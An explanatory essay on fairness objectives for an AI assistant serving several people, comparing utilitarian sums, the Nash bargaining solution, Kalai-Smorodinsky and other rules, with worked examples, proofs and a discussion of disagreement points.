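# Nash bargaining and egalitarian objectives for an AI assistant shared by several people

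## What does an assistant shared by several people have to decide?

An AI assistant often works for more than one person. A couple may share a household robot, a team may give one software agent access to all its calendars, and a company may use the same language model to answer every customer. When these people want different things, the assistant's behaviour determines how much each of them gets, whether or not anyone chose a rule for it. Welfare economics and game theory express such a rule as an objective, a formula that combines everyone's results into a single number for the assistant to maximise. The most common formula adds up how well each person does. The main alternatives are to multiply people's gains, as John Nash proposed in his 1950 theory of bargaining, or to improve the position of whoever does worst.

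Most current assistants have no explicit rule of this kind. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of assistants built on large language models, points to their design, in which the standard chat format has a single "user" role and training usually reduces people's feedback to one score. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models requests from several simulated users at once. Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when the requests conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%, and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol from 94.2% to 86.8%. The test based its right answers on a fixed ranking of authority, with a chief executive above an engineer, so the scores measure obedience to a given ranking and don't address what an assistant owes two people of equal standing.

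### Utilities, policies and the feasible set

Suppose an assistant serves n people. Person i's utility, Uᵢ, is a number for how good an outcome is for that person. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the usual way to obtain such numbers using gambles. A chosen bad outcome gets utility 0 and a chosen good one gets utility 1. An outcome in between has utility s if the person is indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble that yields the good outcome with probability s and the bad one otherwise. The numbers reflect strength of preference, but the choice of endpoints is arbitrary, so any rescaled version aUᵢ + b, with a > 0, describes the same person equally well, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature.

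A policy π is the assistant's full rule for choosing actions, which may include randomisation. Each policy gives each person an expected utility, producing a list (U₁(π), …, Uₙ(π)). The feasible set is the set of all such lists.

Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant that has one week of working time. If it spends a fraction x of the week on Ana's tasks and the rest on Ben's, the result is worth 10x to Ana and 4(1 − x) to Ben. The straight-line formula means that Ana is indifferent between getting half the week for certain and a coin toss for all of it or none. The possible outcomes lie on a line from (10, 0), where Ana gets the whole week, to (0, 4), where Ben does. If the assistant may also sit idle, the feasible set is the triangle under that line, with its third corner at (0, 0).

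Randomising makes any feasible set convex, meaning that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. Critch (2017) uses this fact in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, which studies two parties who might build or buy one machine together. The machine first draws a random number, then permanently follows policy π with probability p and policy π′ otherwise. Each person's expected utility is then p·Uᵢ(π) + (1 − p)·Uᵢ(π′), which gives a point on the line between the two policies' outcomes. Ana and Ben can reach the points on their line by splitting the hours. If the assistant could take on only one indivisible project that week, choosing it by a fair coin flip would still give them expected utilities of (5, 2).

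An outcome is Pareto optimal when nobody can gain without someone else losing. Every full use of Ana and Ben's week is Pareto optimal, including both extremes, so the criterion rules out idle hours but doesn't determine how to divide the week. Critch also shows that, because the feasible set is convex, every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities, with weights of zero or more. However, no choice of weights singles out a week that Ana and Ben share. If Ana's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w, the weighted sum is largest at x = 1 when w is above 2/7 and at x = 0 when w is below it, and every split ties when w is exactly 2/7.

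### Two settings from machine learning

The standard model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action in each state, a reward and the probabilities of which state comes next. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts it to a group by giving each person a separate reward function while everyone shares the same states, actions and probabilities. A policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions, and a person's utility is the policy's expected reward over time under that person's reward function. Ana and Ben's week can be modelled this way if the state is the number of hours left out of 40 and the action is whose task to do next. Each hour then gives Ana a reward of 0.25 or Ben a reward of 0.1.

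Language models usually get their objective from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. A reward model r then learns a score for each response using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response y beats response y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Because each response gets only one score, the reward model can't record disagreement between annotators, and fitting it merges their preferences into a single compromise. Given unlimited data and an unrestricted reward model, the scores rank responses by their chance of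 beating a randomly drawn alternative, which is the voting rule known as the Borda count. This ranking can differ from a ranking by total utility, because two populations can produce identical comparison data and still differ in which response gives the higher total.

### What the sum does with Ana and Ben

The utilitarian objective is the sum of everyone's utilities. For Ana and Ben it is 10x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + 6x, which is largest at x = 1. An assistant that maximizes it spends the whole week on Ana's tasks, and the outcome is (10, 0).

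The obvious objection to maximizing the sum is that Ben gets nothing, because the sum ignores how value is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half, which the sum ranks as equal. Ben gets nothing here because the utilities are linear. If the value of time rose with its square root, so that the first hours mattered most, the sum would be 10√x + 4√(1 − x), and maximizing it would leave Ben about 14% of the week. People often do have a few urgent tasks and many minor ones, and in such cases maximizing the sum produces a less unequal split than the example suggests, but it still doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum share.

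A second complaint is that the result depends on the units of each person's utilities. Multiplying Ben's utilities by three doesn't change his preferences, but the sum becomes 10x + 12(1 − x), and maximizing it gives him the whole week, as would any factor above 2.5. Alamdari and colleagues argue that this is a problem for learned rewards, because an observer who watches someone behave optimally can recover a reward function that explains the behaviour but can't distinguish it from a rescaled copy. A natural fix is to rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 at their worst policy to 1 at their best. Ana and Ben then score x and 1 − x, so the sum is 1 for every split and the rule can't choose between them.

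Using the sum therefore requires an interpersonal comparison, here a judgement that one unit for Ana matters as much as one unit for Ben. Many modern economists reject such comparisons. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends them on common-sense, conceptual and practical grounds, and draws on Francis Edgeworth's idea of using a just perceivable increment of happiness as the unit. If such a common unit exists, the complaint no longer holds in principle, but an assistant that learns only from people's choices still couldn't find the unit.

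Maximizing the sum also gives Ben no reason to share. Critch observes that parties who dislike the terms of a joint machine will fall back on separate ones, so the joint machine will never exist. If a cheap assistant of his own would be worth even 1 to Ben, he does better by leaving, and Ana also loses if she can't keep the shared assistant without his half of the bill. This objection is weaker if Ben cannot leave, as when an employer chose the software, or if Ana can pay him for the lost hours.

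Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the best-known argument for adding people's utilities. He assumed that each person's ranking of gambles and the overall ranking all obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and that a gamble is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The overall ranking must then be a sum of individual utilities on suitably chosen scales. The crucial step compares a coin toss that benefits either both people or neither with one that benefits exactly one of them. Each person has the same even chance of benefiting in both tosses, so the tosses are equally good, and the overall ranking gives no extra credit for spreading benefits evenly.

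Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that anyone who thinks equality is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject that step's premise about gambles. She defends Harsanyi against a different objection, from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, that utilities built from gambles need not measure well-being. She thinks talk of well-being was never precise enough to pick out a rival quantity. A more practical problem for a shared assistant is that the theorem guarantees that suitable scales exist but doesn't identify them, so the problem with units remains. The theorem also assumes that people agree about the facts. Critch proves that when two parties hold different beliefs about the world, maximizing a sum with fixed weights is in general not even Pareto optimal. The weights have to shift over time towards the party whose beliefs better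 predict what the machine observes.

### The alternatives, and a method with a misleading name

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates two jobs that ordinary RLHF runs together: estimating each party's utility from comparisons, and choosing the function that turns the list of utilities into one number. The main candidates for that function, apart from the sum, are these:

- The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of everyone's gains over a disagreement point, which is what each person would get with no joint policy. Nash derived it from a short list of axioms.
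- Nash social welfare is the product of the utilities themselves, with no separate disagreement point.
- Maximin makes the lowest utility as high as possible, and has scale problems of its own because it compares people's levels.
- Leximin is maximin with ties broken by the second-lowest utility, then the third-lowest, and so on.

Nash's name is also attached to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player of a game can do better by changing strategy alone. "Nash learning from human feedback" is named after the equilibrium and does not involve bargaining between users. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another. They then look for the policy π, in effect a version of the language model, that maximises its win rate against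 the strongest rival policy π′. These two policies are the players, and because one's wins are the other's losses, they have nothing to bargain over. Nash learning and Nash bargaining are easy to confuse because there is a lot of work on Nash learning. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, list nine follow-up algorithms, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same two-player zero-sum game to diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators.

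The method can handle majority preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single score per response can represent. The equilibrium policy produces each response a third of the time. The method also has a welfare guarantee, but it concerns the utilitarian total. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, the unregularised method has essentially the smallest worst-case loss of total utility among rules that use only anonymous comparisons.

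This game represents individual users only through the pooled win rate and doesn't include their own utilities or fallbacks. If Ana and Ben each vote for whichever split of the week suits them better, any two different splits get one vote each, and every policy is an equilibrium. If a colleague who wants the same tasks done as Ana also votes, the split with more time for those tasks always wins two votes to one. The equilibrium then gives Ana's tasks the entire week, and Ben again gets nothing.

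## What is the Nash bargaining solution, and why might it be fair?

Two people who share an assistant face what economists call a bargaining problem, in which both gain from cooperating but want different terms. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, had in mind cases such as trade between two nations or wage talks between an employer and a union. He wanted a rule for how much each side should expect to get.

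The Nash bargaining solution starts from the disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂), the utilities the two people get if they agree on nothing. Among the feasible outcomes that leave neither person worse off than at d, it selects the one that maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), the product of their gains. The restriction is necessary because two losses also multiply to a positive number.

Suppose neither Ana nor Ben can use the assistant without an agreement, so d = (0, 0). The product is 10x × 4(1 − x) = 40x(1 − x). It is zero if either of them gets the whole week, and largest at x = 1/2, where each gets 20 of the 40 hours and the outcome is (5, 2). A different d can change this answer a good deal.

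Maximizing the product means comparing percentage changes in each person's gain. Suppose Ana has 30 hours and Ben has 10. Moving one hour from Ana to Ben reduces her gain by about 3% and increases his by 10%, so the product rises. Once they have 20 hours each, moving an hour increases one person's gain by 5% and reduces the other's by 5%, so the product can't rise any further. The numbers 10 and 4 don't affect this split. Ana would still get half the week if the full week were worth 1,000 to her.

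### Nash's axioms

Nash started with conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable solution should meet, and proved that only maximizing the product meets them all. Modern textbooks usually list four axioms.

The first is Pareto optimality. It excludes idle hours, which neither Ana nor Ben would have any reason to defend.

The symmetry axiom says that if the problem looks the same after the two people swap places, both must get the same gain. Nash justified this by assuming that the two have equal bargaining skill. For an assistant, a better justification is that the users have equal standing. If nothing about their utilities distinguishes them, the assistant could favour one only for a reason like whose account came first. The axiom is a poor fit when one user pays most of the bill or has authority over the other.

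Invariance to rescaling means that replacing a person's utilities uᵢ with auᵢ + b, where a > 0, doesn't change which actual outcome the rule selects. Unlike a sum, such a rule doesn't need a common unit of utility. Invariance also stops people from manipulating the result by declaring rescaled utilities, which *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* notes they can do with a plain sum.

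The last axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the disputed one. If the rule selects an outcome from a feasible set and some of the other outcomes then become unavailable, the rule must still select the same outcome. (This differs from the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which concerns gambles and is violated by the Nash product.) Nash argued that two people who would accept an outcome as fair should also be willing to rule out some of the alternatives in advance, which leaves them with the smaller set. Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, compares the axiom to consistency in one person's choices and considers it especially suitable when an arbitrator proposes the solution, and a shared assistant is much closer to an arbitrator than to either bargainer.

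Leaving ties aside, maximizing the sum of utilities satisfies all of these axioms except invariance. Anyone who has a trustworthy common unit for measuring everyone's utility therefore has little need for Nash's argument.

### The proof

The proof is short, and it shows where each axiom does its work. First shift everyone's utilities so that d = (0, 0).

1. Find the feasible outcome with the largest product. There is one because the feasible set is bounded and includes its own boundary. There is only one because the set is convex: if two different outcomes tied, the point halfway between them would have a larger product.
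2. Divide each person's utilities by what that person gets at this outcome, which moves it to (1, 1). Invariance guarantees that the division doesn't affect the choice. For Ana and Ben, the divisors are 5 and 2.
3. Check that no feasible outcome now has a total above 2. Suppose some outcome (a, b) did. By convexity, the assistant could move a small fraction t of the way from (1, 1) towards it. The product there would be 1 + t(a + b − 2) + t²(a − 1)(b − 1). When t is small enough, the t² term is negligible and the product exceeds 1, which contradicts step 1.
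4. Draw a square that contains the whole feasible set, has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 and is symmetric about the diagonal u₁ = u₂. If this square were the feasible set, symmetry would put the solution on the diagonal, and Pareto optimality would push it out to (1, 1).
5. The real feasible set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1). Independence of irrelevant alternatives therefore makes (1, 1) its solution too. Undoing the division gives back the outcome with the largest product.

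Conversely, maximizing the product satisfies the axioms, which is easy to confirm. For example, tripling Ben's utilities triples every product, so their order stays the same.

The disputed axiom, independence, isn't needed for Ana and Ben. Step 2 turns their feasible set into a triangle with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), which is symmetric, so Pareto optimality, symmetry and invariance are enough to give (5, 2). Independence matters only when the feasible set is still asymmetric after rescaling.

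The Pareto optimality axiom is nearly redundant. *Social Contract II* (Binmore, 1988) cites a theorem by Alvin Roth showing that the other axioms imply it if each person is also required to gain something. If symmetry is also dropped, the remaining axioms allow a family of solutions, each of which maximizes a product of people's gains with weights that can be unequal.

### A scale on which the sum and the minimum agree

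The Nash solution's two main rivals are maximizing total utility, as a utilitarian would, and maximizing the utility of the worst-off person. After the division in step 3, (1, 1) has the largest total of any feasible outcome. It also has the largest minimum, because if both people had more than 1, the total would be above 2. Supporters of both rivals could therefore choose the Nash solution, provided that they measured utility in these units.

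If we measure Ana's utility in units of 5 and Ben's in units of 2, giving Ana a fraction x of the week and Ben the rest yields utilities of 2x and 2(1 − x). The minimum is largest at x = 1/2, and the total is 2 for every split, so x = 1/2 ties with all the others on the total. If each person's utility instead grows with the square root of their time, the Nash split is still half and half, and the rescaled utilities are √(2x) and √(2(1 − x)). Both their sum and their minimum are then largest only at x = 1/2.

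Other splits fail this test. Suppose Ana gets 60% of the week and Ben gets 40%, and choose units in which that split gives each of them exactly 1. If x is Ana's share, the sum becomes 1.67x + 2.5(1 − x), and maximising it gives Ben everything. *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation* quotes the general principle from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed in 1969 that an outcome be accepted only if some scaling of the utilities makes it both equitable and efficient.

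Binmore, who defends the Nash solution as a prediction about rational bargainers, thinks that arguments like this give it no ethical merit. He considers the argument that the solution is fair because each person gains exactly one unit, and calls it window-dressing because the units are derived from the solution itself. Shapley's principle is harder to dismiss, because its demand for the largest sum excludes every other split of Ana and Ben's week. But Binmore's main objection, that ethical decisions require comparing one person's gains with another's, still applies because Nash's axioms rule out such comparisons.

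Suppose Ben needs the assistant to arrange urgent medical care and Ana wants help choosing curtains. If both value time linearly, the Nash solution still gives each of them half the week, because it doesn't compare how much the help matters to each person. An assistant that knows Ben's need is greater should take that into account. The better argument for the Nash solution is that an assistant often can't make such comparisons reliably, or its users would never accept them, and it still has to divide the week.

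### More people and unequal weights

For n people, the solution maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)…(uₙ − dₙ), and the axioms and proof carry over almost unchanged. If everyone values time linearly and nobody benefits from anyone else's tasks, each person gets 1/n of the week.

Suppose a colleague joins Ana and Ben and wants the same tasks done as Ana does. Each hour on those tasks now benefits two people, so the product is proportional to x²(1 − x), which is largest at x = 2/3. Ben gets a third of the week, whereas a majority vote between splits would have left him with nothing. His share still shrinks as more people with Ana's interests join, and would be a tenth if there were nine of them, including Ana. Whether this is right depends on whether the week should be divided among people or among kinds of work. The axioms for n people imply that it should be divided among people.

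Vartiainen shows that without the symmetry axiom, the remaining axioms lead to a weighted product in which each person's gain is raised to a power αᵢ. If Ana's power is β and Ben's is 1 − β, Ana gets a fraction β of the week. If Ana pays 60% of the bill, the assistant could use β = 0.6, which gives (6, 1.6). No weights make the weighted sum single out this split, whereas with the product a small change in weight always causes a small change in hours.

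### Offers and counter-offers

Nash's axioms describe an agreement but not how people reach it. The economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled that haggling in 1982. In his model, Ana proposes a split, and Ben accepts or rejects it. If he rejects it, time passes and he makes a counter-offer, and so on without limit. Each round of delay multiplies the value of any agreement by a discount factor δ, slightly less than 1.

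Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) show in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that this game has only one equilibrium in which every threat is credible. In that equilibrium, each person offers the other a share worth exactly as much to them as refusing and waiting a round, and the first offer is accepted. With δ = 0.9, whichever of Ana and Ben went first would propose keeping about 52.6% of the week.

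Let Ana's proposal give her utility a and Ben utility b, and let Ben's proposal give them a′ and b′. Each offer gives the other person exactly what waiting is worth to them, so b = δb′ and a′ = δa. It follows that ab = δab′ = a′b′, so both proposals have the same product of utilities. As the delay between offers shrinks, δ approaches 1 and both proposals converge to the point where this product is largest. For Ana and Ben, this is again (5, 2).

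If one of them is more impatient, the limit is a weighted product instead. For example, if Ana's value from an agreement decays twice as fast as Ben's, she gets a third of the week. This is a plausible prediction but an unattractive rule for an assistant, because the person with the urgent deadline gets less help. Binmore and colleagues also describe a version in which people fear a collapse in talks rather than delay. The weights in that version are equal, which makes it the better model for an assistant that treats its users alike.

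The result doesn't extend neatly to larger groups. In an example by Avner Shaked, which Binmore and colleagues reproduce, three people take turns proposing, and every division of the total can be an equilibrium if they don't discount the future too heavily. If people are restricted to strategies that ignore the history of the talks, there is again only one equilibrium. Rasmusen (2020) notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that no strategic model of bargaining among n people has become standard. The case for using the product in a team of ten therefore rests mostly on the axioms.

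### When Ben has less to ask for

Now suppose Ben has only 20 hours of useful work, so his tasks are worth at most 2 in total. This removes outcomes above 2 for Ben from the feasible set, but (5, 2) remains, so by the independence axiom it is still the Nash solution. Ben gets every hour he can use, and Ana gets half of what she wanted.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes a rule that responds to the change. Each person gets the same fraction of the most they could gain without pushing the other below d, and that fraction is as large as possible. The maximum gains are now 10 for Ana and 2 for Ben. If Ana gets a fraction x of her maximum, Ben gets 4(1 − x)/2 = 2(1 − x) of his. These fractions are equal at x = 2/3, so the outcome is about (6.67, 1.33), and Ben's time falls from 20 hours to 13 hours and 20 minutes.

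The philosopher David Gauthier defended a closely related principle in terms of concessions. A person's relative concession is the fraction of their best possible gain that they give up. Ana concedes half and Ben concedes nothing under the Nash solution, while each concedes a third under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Gauthier held that rational people would minimise the largest relative concession, because nobody can expect another person to concede more than they would themselves. Binmore objects that this argument uses "concession" to mean both a ratio in a formula and a move in a negotiation, and that self-interested people have no particular reason to equalise the ratio.

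A defender of Nash can reply that Ben's first 20 hours of work matter to him just as much as before. The only tasks gone from his list are ones the assistant was never going to do, so it is odd that he should lose almost seven hours of help. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also gives Ben a reason to pad his list, because he gets his 20 hours back if he persuades the assistant that he has 40 hours of useful work. Under the Nash solution, the extra tasks make no difference.

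Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with an axiom now known as individual monotonicity, and there is a strong example on their side too. In Vartiainen's version of the axiom, if new outcomes become available and each person's best possible result stays the same, nobody should end up worse off. Suppose an upgrade lets the assistant finish all of Ana's work and still produce 1.4 for Ben, while their best possible results remain 10 and 2. The Nash solution moves from (5, 2), with a product of 10, to (10, 1.4), with a product of 14, so Ben loses even though the upgrade made nothing harder to do. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both of them more than before.

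| Situation | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original week | (5, 2) | (5, 2) |
| Ben's tasks worth at most 2 | (5, 2) | (6.67, 1.33) |
| Same limit, after the upgrade | (10, 1.4) | (8.13, 1.63) |

But the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule protects people from losing when the feasible set grows only if everyone's best result stays fixed. If Ben finds another 20 hours of useful work, the situation goes back to the original week, and Ana drops from 6.67 to 5 even though the assistant can do everything it could before. Vartiainen shows that if a rule is Pareto optimal and symmetric, and nobody ever loses when the feasible set grows, then it must give everyone equal gains. That rule depends on the units used to measure each person's gains.

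Vartiainen also reports the criticism that independence, a condition borrowed from one person's choices, may not suit two opponents, because unused alternatives can affect real bargaining through their strategic value. Binmore answers that if removing outcomes leaves the same negotiating strategies in equilibrium, the result should stay the same. He adds that the known game leading to the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, devised by Hervé Moulin, has peculiar rules. The players first bid probabilities for the right to propose, and a referee then runs a lottery that uses the winning bid.

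The Nash solution can be derived without the disputed axiom. Vartiainen presents a derivation, which he credits to Terje Lensberg and William Thomson, that uses continuity and a stability condition instead. To illustrate stability, suppose that three people with unrelated tasks each get a third of the week, and one of them leaves with her hours. When the other two apply the rule to the remaining hours, they should get the same shares as before. These two conditions, combined with Pareto optimality, invariance and equal treatment of people whatever their names, give the Nash solution. Stability is useful in a team where people join and leave projects, but the argument works only if one rule has to cover groups of every size.

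In one respect, the Nash solution suits an assistant better than the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which requires the assistant to know what each person would get from a week devoted entirely to them. The assistant will rarely observe this, and users have a reason to exaggerate it.

### Risk aversion and side payments

Invariance stops people from gaining by changing their units, but the shape of their utility functions still affects the result. Suppose that Ben's utility is 4√(1 − x), with no limit on his useful work. This makes him risk-averse. He would accept 10 hours for certain in place of a coin toss between all 40 and none, while Ana would still demand 20. The product 40x√(1 − x) is largest at x = 2/3, so Ben gets 13 hours and 20 minutes instead of 20 hours.

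This is a general pattern. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, cite earlier results that risk aversion is a disadvantage under Nash's solution when people divide goods or other riskless things. A cautious bargainer will settle for less to avoid a breakdown, and maximizing the product also gives that person less. An assistant meant to be fair has no obvious reason to do the same, and doing so would give Ben a reason to hide his caution from it.

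One reply is that Ben's utility may follow a square root because his first few hours cover the urgent tasks, rather than because he fears risk. In that case, a third of the week already gives him 58% of the value of a full week, while Ana's two-thirds gives her 67%, and the split looks reasonable. If he simply dislikes gambling, it looks much worse. Utilities measured with gambles can't distinguish the two cases, so the assistant would need other information to know which it faces.

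Risk aversion can also be an advantage. Roth and Rothblum studied risky agreements that might leave someone worse off than no agreement. A more risk-averse person needs better terms to accept such an agreement, and can get them under Nash's solution. Osborne found another exception in a strategic model, where a person's greater risk aversion can hurt the opponent and someone may even want to appear more risk-averse than he is.

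The side-payment objection is that the Nash solution can waste opportunities when people can pay each other. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. Without payments, the Nash solution gives each of them 50 tokens, worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. Both would do far better if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice for her half.

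Ana and Ben have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a unit of utility is worth $10 to each of them. Splitting the week evenly gives Ana $50 of value and Ben $20. If Ana instead takes the whole week and pays Ben $35, she ends up with $65 and he gets $35, so both prefer this to the even split.

The fault lies in leaving payments out of the feasible set. The same formula applies once they are included. Nash showed in his paper that when both people value money linearly and can pay each other freely, the solution maximises the total and divides the gain over the disagreement point d equally. With d = (0, 0), Ana and Ben would get $50 each, so all the improvement over an even split of hours would go to Ben. If they treat the even split as their fallback and bargain only over the extra $30, Ana gets $65 and Ben gets $35.

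Readers of the token example disagreed about whether equal money is fair. One argued that it ignores Bob's much greater ability to use the tokens. The author replied that the two people's claims are equal because the billion dollars requires both their consent, although Bob should first recover anything he spent acquiring his ability.

Payments also have practical limits. Colleagues can't normally bill each other for an employer's software, and a user with little money may sell hours that he badly needs. Where payment is unsuitable, the assistant could let people trade time across weeks, so that Ana gets most of its time this week and Ben gets most of it in a later week. Trading helps only if their busy weeks differ.

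## What should count as the outcome if the users cannot agree?

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of people's gains over the disagreement point, so somebody has to decide where that point lies. So far it has mostly been (0, 0), so neither Ana nor Ben gets anything without an agreement. Suppose instead that Ana could get her own assistant, worth 4 to her, while Ben has no alternative. Then d = (4, 0), and the product (10x − 4) × 4(1 − x) is largest at x = 0.7, which gives (7, 1.2) instead of (5, 2). Ben's help falls from 20 hours to 12, although neither his tasks nor the shared assistant has changed.

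Ana's own assistant is worth as much to her as 16 hours of the shared one. The Nash solution gives her those 16 hours and divides the other 24 equally, so she gets 28 and Ben gets 12. The same method works for any disagreement point if both people value time linearly and the resulting shares fit within the week. For each extra hour that a person's fallback is worth, they get another half hour of the shared assistant's time and the other person gets half an hour less.

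Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a designer must specify this fallback but usually leaves it implicit. Other bargaining rules need it too. The egalitarian solution, for example, maximises the smallest gain over the fallback d, so it moves from about (2.86, 2.86) to (5.71, 1.71) when Ana's fallback rises from 0 to 4.

### An idle assistant, or separate ones

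The simplest fallback is for the assistant to do nothing until its users agree, which keeps their wealth and outside opportunities out of the calculation. But idleness can hurt one person more than another. Suppose the assistant also runs Ben's medication reminders, which take no working time and are worth 2 to him. If disagreement means switching everything off, then d = (0, −2), and the Nash solution gives Ana 30 hours and Ben 10. Ben gets less help because he depends more on the assistant. A designer can avoid this by suspending only the disputed work and leaving the reminders on.

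Idleness is also unrealistic if people would fall back on separate assistants, as Critch expects. This could lead to disputes between a couple's two domestic robots, or to an arms race between two nations that leaves each less time to make sure its systems are safe. Separate assistants are a more realistic fallback, but the value of this fallback is hard to determine because what Ana gets from her machine may depend on what Ben's machine does. It also carries existing advantages into the result, since Ana benefits more from the shared assistant if she can afford a good one of her own and Ben can't.

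Ana's option to leave justifies giving her at least 4, which is what she would get by leaving. The extra eight hours need some other argument, because the even split already gives her 5 and so she has no reason to go. Under what economists call the outside option principle, an alternative affects the bargain only if it is better than what the person would have got anyway. On this view, d should describe a temporary impasse, in which both people wait and keep talking, and the value of leaving for good should only set a minimum.

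| Value of Ana's own assistant | Nash solution with it as the disagreement point | Nash solution from (0, 0) with it as a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 2) | (5, 2) |
| 4 | (7, 1.2) | (5, 2) |
| 6 | (8, 0.8) | (6, 1.6) |
| 8 | (9, 0.4) | (8, 0.8) |

The floor keeps both people willing to share and transfers much less of Ana's advantage. It can't remove the advantage entirely, because someone with a very good alternative will leave if the terms are worse than that alternative.

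### The status quo

If an assistant is already in use, the outcome of disagreement could be that it carries on as before. People can observe the status quo instead of guessing at it, and they may have made plans that rely on it.

Machine learning researchers often use this fallback, with training objectives in place of people. In *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) treat the tasks that a single network has to learn as the bargainers. If the tasks disagree, the network's parameters stay as they are. A task's gain from a small update is the rate at which the update improves that task. At each step, the method chooses the update with the largest product of gains, subject to a size limit, and the new parameters become the fallback for the next step. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) applies this procedure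 on top of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, with several reward objectives as the bargainers. Because the fallback changes at each step, the model before fine-tuning is the fallback only for the first step.

Resetting the fallback at every step can change the answer. If Ana's hours and Ben's hours are two parameters and the assistant starts idle, neither person's hours directly affect the other's utility. Each update therefore adds the same number of hours for both, and they end with 20 each. This remains true if Ben's utility is 4√(1 − x), although a single bargain over the whole week then gave him only 13 hours and 20 minutes because of his diminishing returns. Small repeated bargains avoid this reduction because each one depends only on the direction in which his utility rises.

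Navon and colleagues report that, on a benchmark for predicting molecular properties, their method performed 62% worse on average than separate models for each task, while adding up the losses performed 178% worse. Another method that ignored the losses' scale but involved no bargaining was 78% worse, so most of the improvement seems to come from ignoring scale.

The main fault of using the status quo is that it protects whoever is already doing well. If the assistant currently spends the whole week on Ana's tasks, Ben can gain only if Ana loses, so bargaining changes nothing. A similar problem arises when a language model serves one group badly before fine-tuning. That group's poor starting point counts as its fallback, and the better-served group keeps its lead unless everyone can improve. The status quo is easier to defend when people chose it together than when it depends on who happened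 to set up the account.

### A coin flip over who controls the assistant

If Ana and Ben cannot agree, they could toss a fair coin, with the winner controlling the assistant for the week. The expected result of this fallback is (5, 2), which is on the line of Pareto optimal outcomes, so no agreement can improve on it for both of them and the bargaining solution is also (5, 2). They can both gain from an agreement if their first hours with the assistant matter most. For example, if utility grows with the square root of time, the coin toss is still worth (5, 2), but splitting the week evenly gives about (7.07, 2.83), which the Nash solution selects.

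The coin flip gives people equal chances whatever they own, and nobody has to report an outside option. Its weakness is that each person's fallback depends on what the others would do with full control. Suppose Ana would delete Ben's old files to save herself a little trouble, and the deletion is worth -4 to him. The coin flip is now worth about 5 to her and 0 to him, since his win and his loss cancel out. With these fallbacks, the Nash solution gives Ana about 30 hours. Ben loses ten hours of help because of a deletion that Ana barely wants and no agreement would include. Limiting what the winner may do would solve this, but the designer would then have to choose the limits.

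### Everyone acting alone

The disagreement outcome could also be the Nash equilibrium of a game in which people act separately. *Learning Equilibria of a Stochastic Game on Gaussian Interference Channels* (2015), which studies radio transmitters that interfere with one another's signals, describes choosing the disagreement outcome as a major problem and says that an equilibrium is the more common choice. Each transmitter controls its own power, so it is clear what acting alone means in that setting.

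Ana and Ben share one assistant, so they have no game whose equilibrium could serve as the fallback until someone divides control of the assistant between them. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021) raises this difficulty in engineering design, where an equilibrium fallback requires the players to split the design variables beforehand. If Ana directs the assistant for the first half of the week and Ben for the second, the equilibrium is (5, 2), but this result is determined entirely by how control was divided.

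Some optimisers compute such an equilibrium themselves. Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, divide a network's parameters into blocks, one for each objective. The optimiser first updates each block to reduce only its own objective's loss. When the blocks have nearly stopped changing, the current losses become the disagreement point. The optimiser then adjusts all the parameters together to maximise the product of the objectives' improvements over that point.

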